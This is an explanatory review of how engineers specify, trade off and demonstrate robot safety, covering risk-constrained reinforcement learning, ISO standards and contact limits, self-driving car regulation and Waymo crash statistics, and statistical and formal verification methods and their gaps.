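He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for every step it spent within 50 cm of an obstacle, and the training limited the CVaR of its total cost. They varied the share of runs that the limit covered:

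| Worst share of runs | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 86% | 12% |

CVaR alone does not explain the new method's low collision rate. Two earlier CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24% of runs, while a method that limits only the average cost collided in 4%. This average-cost method had the lowest average cost, 1.17 compared with 1.52 for the new method, but it collided more often than the new method did. This suggests that average cost is a poor guide to safety, although the difference in collision rates, 2.3 percentage points, is smaller than the variation between training runs.

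He and colleagues then ran the policy on a real robot 500 times in a laboratory with the same layout. It reached the goal in 90% of trials and collided in 8%, almost five times the simulated rate. They also checked whether small sensor errors could make the robot choose an action that led to a collision in the next step. About 99% of states passed this check both in simulation and in the laboratory, so the check did not reveal the increase in collisions.

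In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to insert an object into a partly filled slot without knowing the slot's exact position. With a CVaR limit on the worst 5% of predicted safety margins, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials and never violated its contact limits. A nearly risk-neutral version succeeded in 55% of trials and one with a chance constraint in 50%, and both made unwanted contact.

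In theory, meeting the CVaR limit also guarantees that a chance constraint is met. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so if the average violation over the worst 5% of outcomes is at most zero, the arm stays safe with at least 95% probability. The simulated controller does not have this guarantee, because it estimates CVaR from a limited number of samples and penalises violations of the limit rather than forbidding them.

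### When caution stops the robot

For the wheeled robot, caution and success went together, because a collision ended the run. In other tasks, a robot has to take risks to make progress. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, that limited how low its reward could fall in the worst 5% or 25% of runs. They compared these with ordinary training on the real robot:

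| Policy | Success on a ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 55% | 85% | 1.05 |
| Worst 25% | 70% | 60% | 1.31 |
| Ordinary training | 30% | 55% | 1.35 |

The grass was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath, and the robot had to stay on its feet for 80 seconds. The most cautious policy did this best, but it failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials because its steps were too short. With 15 trials per policy and terrain, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

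Zeng and Dixit also let the robot try all three policies and choose among them by the reward it collected. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy, although that policy had kept it upright most often. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this method does not favour safer policies with a lower reward.

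*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) shows the trade-off between avoiding severe harm and completing tasks. In one simulated task, entering a danger zone earned 10 points with a 90% probability and lost 90 points otherwise. The average was zero, so it did not penalize entering, whereas CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes counted the full loss of 90. In another task, the robot had to push an object past obstacles. Planning with CVaR reduced collisions by about 40%, but the robot completed the task less often.

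CVaR is still less restrictive than planning for the worst case. *RCSP* (2026) describes a planner that samples possible futures and judges each action by the worst one. A single freak sample can then make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour. If the planner instead uses CVaR and averages the worst five of 100 samples, the freak one gets only a fifth of the weight.

*TravSUITE* (2026) makes its vehicle more cautious when it is moving fast and lets it accept more risk when it is making little progress. This may be reasonable if the vehicle risks only damage to itself, but a robot that did the same among people would accept a greater risk of injuring someone because it was stuck.

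### Rare events and a common scale

CVaR depends on the events that engineers have the least data about. If they test route B 100 times, there is a 37% chance that they never see the harm of 46. They would then conclude that the robot causes a harm of at most 1 on that route, and prefer route B to route A.

Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount. Suppose the engineers realise that on route A the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire with a harm of one million. The CVaR over the worst 1% of runs rises from 10 to 110, while the VaR stays at 10. Shapiro and Li note that some researchers consider this sensitivity an advantage, because a risk measure should take large losses into account. But most of the CVaR now comes from an event the engineers will probably never see in testing. If the true probability of a fire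 is one in ten million, the CVaR is only 20.

People can also dispute the numbers assigned to harm. A harm of 46 means something only if people agree that it is 46 times as bad as a harm of 1. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this problem by expressing all costs in money, which works for repairs and delays. If injuries were on the same scale, a robot could stay within its limit by damaging itself less and hurting people more. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for injuries, but they still have to decide how many bruises are as bad as a broken hip.

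Even with an agreed scale, CVaR does not depend on who is harmed. It is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on the probability distribution of harm, so a route on which every accident injures the same night nurse has the same CVaR as one that spreads the same injuries over hundreds of visitors.

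## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A chance constraint needs a permitted probability of failure, an expected-cost constraint needs a limit, and CVaR needs the share of worst outcomes to average over. Standards committees, governments and manufacturers choose these numbers, which don't follow from any theorem. In doing so, they decide how much harm other people may have to bear.

### Tolerable risk in engineering standards

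For decades, international standards have defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk rather than the absence of all risk. ISO and IEC, which publish international standards for machines and electrical equipment, provide instructions for standards writers in Guide 51. Its first edition (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a wording taken from a 1986 guide. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), defines it as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

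ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding, because every product carries some risk, and they advise standards writers to avoid the word where possible. For example, a "safety helmet" should be called a "protective helmet".

Guide 51 contains no number for tolerable risk. A committee can derive one from society's values, what the product has to do, cost effectiveness, or a balance between "the ideal of absolute safety" and what is achievable, and it has to review the level when new technology makes improvements affordable. Suppose a bumper that halves the injuries from a warehouse cart costs £5,000 today and £50 in ten years. The same cart without a bumper might count as safe today and unsafe in ten years.

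To reach a tolerable level, designers first identify the likely users, the intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. They then list the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC prescribe the order of measures:

1. inherently safe design, such as a lighter and slower cart
2. guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a scanner that stops the cart
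3. information for users, such as training and warning signs.

Design comes first because a light cart stays light, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore a warning sign. A manufacturer may not substitute a warning for a better design or a guard. The safety filters that keep a learning robot inside an invariant set would probably count as protective devices, since they can fail and leave a heavy robot moving fast.

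### Absolute and relative safety

Philosophers distinguish absolute safety, which requires that an accident be impossible, from relative safety, which requires that the risk of one be low enough. An advantage of the absolute concept is that nobody can honestly call a robot safe if it could injure someone. But if no real robot meets this standard, the word "safe" can't help anyone choose between a less dangerous robot and a more dangerous one.

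Everyday language gives some support to the relative concept of safety. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) reports that people often use "safe" in comparisons and takes this as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning. The evidence is not conclusive, because people also use absolute terms in comparisons, as when they call one line straighter than another even though a perfectly straight line has no bends.

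Niklas Möller, who worked on the concept with Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, argues in *Safety and decision-making* (2006) that even the relative definition is incomplete, because safety requires reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Common engineering practices make little sense otherwise. For example, an engineer who builds a robot's mount to hold three times the expected load does so partly because the load calculation may be wrong.

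Suppose engineers estimate that two models of delivery robot each have a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year. The first estimate comes from 1,000 robots that worked for a year, ten of which injured someone. The second model is new, and the engineers think its true chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%. Under Guide 51, the two models carry the same risk because the probability and severity are the same, but for Möller the first is safer because its chance of injury is less uncertain.

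Someone who meets one robot faces a 1% chance of injury with either model, as a defender of the narrower definition can point out. But the models differ across a fleet of 1,000. The familiar one will injure about ten people a year, while the new one will injure either nobody or about 20. The company can find out which by running a small trial first, an option that someone given only the 1% figure would not see.

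Möller also rejects the common complaint that the public is irrational to refuse a risk that experts recommend taking. Experts may know very little about a new robot, even if they know more than anyone else. Möller concludes that safety is *intersubjective*, neither a purely objective fact nor a matter of each person's opinion.

### How hard a robot may hit someone

Industrial robots have some of the most precise thresholds. The main international standard for them, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. *Robot safety*, a guide from the machine-guard manufacturer Axelent, explains that the new edition contains a "body model" with limits on the force per square centimetre and the energy of a contact for each part of the body. Axelent takes its energy values from ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for collaborative robots.

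The energy of a moving part is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. If a 2 kg part passes all its energy to the person it hits, the limits allow these speeds:

| Part of the body | Energy limit | Highest speed of a 2 kg part |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.33 m/s |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.70 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 1.26 m/s |
| Pelvis | 2.6 J | 1.61 m/s |

A robot that might touch someone's face has to move at about a quarter of the speed the chest limit allows. Axelent advises against moving a gripper at head height at all.

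The pressure limits matter because energy and force are not enough to predict an injury. A push of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, puts 5 newtons on each square centimetre if it is spread over 10 cm² of padding. Through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 cm², the same push puts 500 newtons on each square centimetre. Even a gentle arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife, so the standard refers to collaborative *applications* and never to "cobots", the industry's name for robots that work beside people.

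According to Axelent, permitted contact may cause pain but not injury. That limit is a value judgement, and a stricter committee could have ruled out pain. A limit that protects a healthy worker may be too high for a frail patient.

Designers can avoid contact by having the robot slow down or stop when a person approaches, much as passive safety requires. They can also let it move fast while nobody is near and limit its force when someone is.

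### Legal thresholds for vehicles

Cars can't meet limits of this kind. A 1,500 kg car at 10 km/h carries about 5,800 joules, more than 2,000 times the limit for the pelvis. Lawmakers instead compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but not all of them use the same kind of driver as the standard.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would cause about one death every 100 days.

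In the same regulation's tests, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The rules thus accept some collisions that a car could avoid only by driving more slowly past anything that might hide a pedestrian, such as a parked van.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two aims. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use must make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport minister has to turn these aims into a statement of principles, after consulting industry, road users and road safety groups, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it.

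The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions. It chose the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier review, the Law Commissions had considered two alternatives, the average driver and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

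Some respondents to an earlier consultation asked for a numerical safety target for self-driving cars, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this because small trials cannot produce enough data, risk varies between types of road, and collision figures are available only after the cars are in use. It proposes to assess how the cars behave instead, and expects that cars which behave like careful drivers will also make the roads safer.

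That expectation could be wrong even if each car drives well. Koopman, the engineer who criticised RSS, points out that cheap self-driving cars may increase traffic. If they cause 20% fewer deaths per kilometre but people travel 30% further, total deaths rise by 4%. The cars could then meet the first aim of the British law but not the second.

The United Nations rules combine both approaches. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) announced in June that the responsible UN forum had approved the rules and expected them to take effect within about a month. UN Regulation 185, the version under which countries recognise each other's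 vehicle approvals, will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Manufacturers keep much discretion under these rules. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a draft from the responsible UN body, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Under the draft, manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply the concept, and no method is presumed better than the others. One company might compare its car with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, and another might use a list of good driving habits. National authorities still have to judge whether the explanation is convincing.

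### Safer than people on average

The simplest argument for a lower safety threshold is that people drive badly. About 40,000 people die on US roads every year, and Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". If self-driving cars were only 10% safer than human drivers and replaced all of them, they would save about 4,000 lives a year. Those lives would be lost each year we waited for a better car.

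Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, agrees that self-driving cars should be no worse than comparable human drivers on average, but considers this only a starting point. In one of his thought experiments, self-driving cars replace all others in the United States and deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child at a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to be outraged by the 10,000 deaths rather than pleased about the 30,000 lives saved.

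Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 10 occupants and 60 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 70, so the cars would pass the European test, which adds up the risk to everyone. They might well fail the draft British principles, which rule out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not put a number on "disproportionate".

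The children's deaths were also avoidable, since a car can stop at a red light. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether a human driver would have done better, whatever the average shows. Skeptic describes a contrasting case from January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in California. A self-driving Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who reportedly had minor injuries.

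Braking had removed almost 90% of the car's energy, and Waymo said its simulation suggested a human would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. If the average driver is the standard, the incident counts in the car's favour. Koopman would also ask whether a good defensive driver would have driven more slowly past parked vehicles near a school. Federal investigators opened a preliminary evaluation.

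Koopman finds "absence of unreasonable risk" insufficient too, at least as used in US safety recalls, where regulators look for a specific defect. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads might become more dangerous without any single fault to repair. The European definition would cover this because it compares overall risk directly.

Koopman therefore wants a car to meet several limits at once. It should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, shift no substantial risk onto any group, follow the rules of the road and avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid. Koopman and Widen list similar criteria. In a constrained Markov decision process, these would be separate constraints, and staying well within one limit wouldn't make up for exceeding another.

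His argument mixes a prediction about what the public will accept with a claim about what it should accept. The prediction has some support from six workshops for the Department for Transport, where participants tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. The moral claim is harder to settle. In the thought experiment, each day that regulators hold the cars back leads to about 82 more deaths, so insisting on every limit is easy to defend if engineers can fix the red-light fault in a week, but much harder if they need ten years.

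### Robots that fall when they stop

For most machines, engineers can fall back on cutting the power. A robot arm then stays on its base and a cart comes to rest, but a two-legged humanoid falls over. Most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025).

A falling humanoid can hit a person with far more energy than the contact limits for robot arms allow. If an 80 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 630 joules. A person underneath who absorbed 1% of that, about 6 joules, would exceed the limit for the pelvis more than twice over.

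An emergency stop can create a new danger. If a humanoid traps a worker's hand, cutting the power may make the robot fall on them. ISO/IEC warn designers in general terms against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. The robot could crouch before it switches off, but its motors, sensors and balance software would have to keep working for another second or so, and one of these may already have failed.

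Keeping people away from a humanoid helps protect them if it falls, but the distance has to be large. If a humanoid 1.8 m tall takes a second to fall while someone walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, that person must be at least 3.3 m away when the fall starts to avoid being hit. A factory can keep people that far away with a fence, but the humanoid then loses much of its advantage over an ordinary robot arm.

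ISO is working on a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. The ISO proposal explains that existing standards leave a gap, because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not apply to factories. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish in May 2028. The project had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. ISO's *Robotics*, the page for that draft, says it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

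The standard can't reasonably require that these robots never fall. Simulated walkers on uneven ground are certain to fall eventually, as Byl and Tedrake showed, and real ones also run out of battery. The committee will have to decide which falls are tolerable and who may be nearby when they happen.

Manufacturers are meanwhile making their own choices, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint. Agility's humanoids work in a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Dexmate has replaced the legs with a heavy wheeled base, which in Guide 51's terms is a safer design rather than a guard. Neura's founder says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This would reduce the area in which it can hit someone, but it wouldn't protect a person kneeling at its feet.

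The report also mentions two incidents that spread widely online in 2026. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid. But there are still few of these machines, and some now weigh almost 90 kg.

Neither incident would fall under the new standard, which covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other places, ISO refers to existing standards such as the one for service robots. A restaurant can't train its guests or keep their children 3.3 m away from a robot, whereas a factory can train its workers and mark out a zone around the robot.

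## How can anyone show that a real robot meets its safety target?

Once a regulator or manufacturer has set a limit on risk, someone has to show that the robot stays within it. Engineers can run the robot and count its failures, draw statistical conclusions from recorded data, or prove something about a model of the robot.

### Counting hours without a failure

A robot that has never failed in a test may still fail later. If it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it completes all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For example, a delivery robot that has made 300 trips without a collision could still have a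 1% chance of a collision on each trip.

To show that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One robot would take 342 years to run that long, and 1,000 robots working around the clock would take 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, engineers need about 4.7 million hours instead. The European Commission's possible criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require 30 million hours without a death.

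A robot has to be much safer than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets a target of one failure per million hours, on average, has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, while one ten times safer has a 74% chance.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's later work. If 1,000 carts run the same software and share a flaw that appears only on wet floors, they could complete millions of hours in a dry summer without a failure.

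Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to road deaths. The US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

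### Waymo's 271 million miles

Robotaxis have now covered almost that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. According to the company's analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*).

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
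|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. Three is a small count, but even the 95% upper bound on the rate of these serious crashes, 0.029 per million miles, is about a seventh of the human rate.

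The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* points out that Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as Kalra and Paddock's rate. The large drop in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but only if deaths fall roughly in line with serious injuries. This might not hold if the software's rare mistakes were unusually severe, such as driving into a group of road workers at full speed.

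Waymo also had to estimate the injury crash rate for human drivers. It used police reports and assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US car insurers' research institute, supports the main result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Crashes that a person would typically report to the police were 68% less frequent overall but 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported.

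Some of the difference may come from where the cars drive. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in this study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed are usually milder. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. None of its five areas gets much snow.

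### New software and new roads

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive.

If engineers discarded all earlier miles after an update, the new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, so it could cover that distance in less than a month. Repeating Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths would take more than 16 months, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then. Engineers can instead compare the old and new versions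 in simulation, but the strength of that evidence depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving.

A new type of road causes the same problem. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where the company began carrying passengers in November 2025. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars drove into an active construction zone on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

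Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. The regulator acted because of the danger to workers in those zones, without waiting for a crash. The 82% figure is for injury crashes on city streets, so the ban doesn't contradict it.

The incidents also show how hard it is to confirm that a repair has worked. Mint's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on freeways after California bars its driverless vehicles* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,800 vehicles after similar incidents in May. It began restoring the rides in late July, and by November its cars were entering construction zones again. Suppose that before the repair, the cars wrongly entered one in every 1,000 construction zones they came to. To show that the repair had at least halved this rate, Waymo would need its cars to pass 6,000 zones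 without wrongly entering any.

### Margins from recorded errors

Prediction errors are much more common than collisions, so engineers can collect data on them faster. *Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to calculate a safety margin, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a barrier function.

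Suppose the cart has a model that predicts its distance from the wall after the next step. The basic method has four steps:

1. The engineers record N steps that they did not use to train the model, for example 99, and measure how far each prediction was from the true distance.
2. They sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. They choose how often the margin may be too small, for example α = 5%. They then take the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 95th. Suppose it is 1.8 cm.
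4. At each new step, they allow for an error of 1.8 cm either way. If the model predicts 10 cm, the range is 8.2 to 11.8 cm, and the safety filter assumes 8.2 cm.

The method requires the new step to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which means all orders of the 100 steps are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

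This 95% is an average over all situations. Suppose the floor is dry in 90% of steps and wet in 10%. If the range always contains the true distance on a dry floor but only half the time on a wet one, the average is 95%, but people near the cart on a wet floor get much less protection than 95% coverage would give them. Zhou and colleagues use a version whose range can be wider in states where errors tend to be larger. This can reduce the difference, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

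The 95% is also an average over the recordings the engineers might have made. With 99 recorded steps, there is a 5% chance that the actual figure for their margin is below 91%.

Showing that a risk is very small still requires a lot of data. If α is one in a million, the required rank exists only if the engineers have recorded at least 999,999 steps. The limit applies to each step separately, so the chance of at least one error beyond the margin grows over a run.

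### When the robot changes its own data

Exchangeability often fails once the robot uses the margin to choose its actions. Suppose the engineers recorded the 99 steps while the cart was moving slowly. Because the margin is only 1.8 cm, the filter lets the cart drive faster. At the higher speed its wheels slip and the errors reach 4 cm, so the recorded errors no longer represent the errors the cart makes.

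In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) used a small simulated robot to stand in for an aircraft on a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images. Conformal prediction turned each estimate into a set of possible states, and a filter allowed only actions that were safe enough for every state in the set. The calibration images came from random places on the taxiway, but a robot under the filter's control visits some places more often than others, so the researchers left the intended safety guarantee unproved. They suggest collecting new images with the filter switched on, recalibrating and repeating, but have not yet studied whether this would establish the guarantee.

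In their tests, stricter conformal settings made the robot fail less often but also left it without any permitted action more often. They proved a guarantee for a robot that always knows its state and never runs out of permitted actions, but the filter limits only the risk of each action, and that risk again adds up over many actions. At their strictest filter setting, which limits the risk to 10% per action, the limit on the total risk reaches 96% after 30 steps.

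*Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues use, corrects the margin while the robot is running. After each step k, it updates the miss rate that sets the next margin:

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k),

where e_k is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a small positive number. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, a miss lowers α_k by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. One miss therefore cancels out 19 hits, and the share of misses approaches 5% in the long run, even if conditions change.

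But the margin widens only after a miss, which is too late if the miss caused a collision. A long-run miss rate of 5% also doesn't limit how many misses occur in any particular hour, and all of them could happen when people are nearby.

### The two numbers in “probably approximately safe”

Some methods certify a learned policy by sampling complete runs. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) does this for simulated control tasks. "Approximately" means that the policy may break its safety rules in up to a share ε of runs. "Probably" refers to the confidence that this limit holds, given that it was inferred from a sample. Prashant and Easwaran use δ for that confidence, but the rest of this section follows many others, including Wu and colleagues, in using δ for the chance that the limit does not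 hold.

The rule of three is the simplest result of this type, with δ = 5% and ε = 3/n. In general, engineers need ln(1/δ)/ε runs without a failure:

| Failure rate ε | Chance of being misled δ | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 13,800 |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 3 million |

Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes many more test runs than raising the confidence in the result. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a robot as "certified safe with 99.9999% confidence" even if it fails once in 1,000 runs.

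δ limits how often a policy with a failure rate above ε would pass the test. It is not the probability that a certified robot is unsafe. If a company tests 20 policies that are all slightly too dangerous, using δ = 0.05, and releases the first one that passes, it has up to a 64% chance of releasing one of them. It can reduce this risk by using a smaller δ for each test or by testing the chosen policy again on new runs.

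These numbers apply only to runs like those the engineers sampled. Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs during training are representative of runs after deployment, and call this assumption trivial. For a real robot, it may be the hardest condition to meet. Their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

### From a proof to a machine

A proof applies only to a model of the robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) worked with a four-wheeled robot intended for inspections at nuclear sites. A separate safety program has to stop the robot immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They verified this program with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, and used a second tool to verify its connection to the rest of the software. They also tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory.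 They state that their method does not verify how sensor data is processed, how messages pass between programs, or whether the whole system is safe.

Each of these gaps could cause a collision. The rule applies only when the robot detects an obstacle, so a robot whose laser scanner misses a glass door can drive into it without breaking the rule. The software also flattens the scanner's three-dimensional measurements into a two-dimensional scan, which may leave out an overhanging shelf.

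Delays can also cause collisions. If a stop message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 5 cm before its brakes engage, so it will reach any obstacle within 5 cm of its path ahead. *Physical AI* warns that a robot's target can also become outdated while the robot is still sensing and computing.

The model may also leave out the part that breaks. For example, a proof about steering and braking would normally assume that the wheels stay attached. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and concluded that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably caused by a wheel coming off.

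Rounding creates a less obvious gap between proofs and real robots. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers usually store only about 16 significant digits. At that precision, calculating 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a verification. The paper studied neural networks that classify images and a verifier meant to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image could alter the network's answer. Jia and Rinard searched where the network was close to changing its answer and found altered images that were within the verified limit but were misclassified. The verifier's reasoning would have been correct if the calculations had used exact numbers.

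Engineers can use verifiers that account for rounding, or add a small margin. For a cart that keeps several centimetres from a wall, an error in the sixteenth digit is harmless. Rounding errors matter most when a decision has almost no margin or a calculation subtracts one very large number from another.

Despite these gaps, a proof can greatly reduce testing. Suppose a learned planner makes at most one dangerous mistake in 1,000 hours, and a safety filter misses at most one in 1,000 of those mistakes. If the planner and filter fail independently, the robot has at most one collision in a million hours. Engineers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, and the second with 3,000 staged mistakes that the filter corrects. A proof that the filter's logic is right lets them focus their testing on its sensors and brakes. But if the planner and filter depend on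 the same camera, fog could make both fail at once, and the risk could be far higher.

Before Waymo releases a version of its system, it combines different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is not unreasonable. It then uses crash statistics to check the results after the release.

### Harms that nobody listed

Even a correct proof about an accurate model covers only the harms that engineers specified. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm could stay well away from the pitcher and still drag it off the table. A barrier function that measured the distance between the arm and the pitcher would remain positive throughout.

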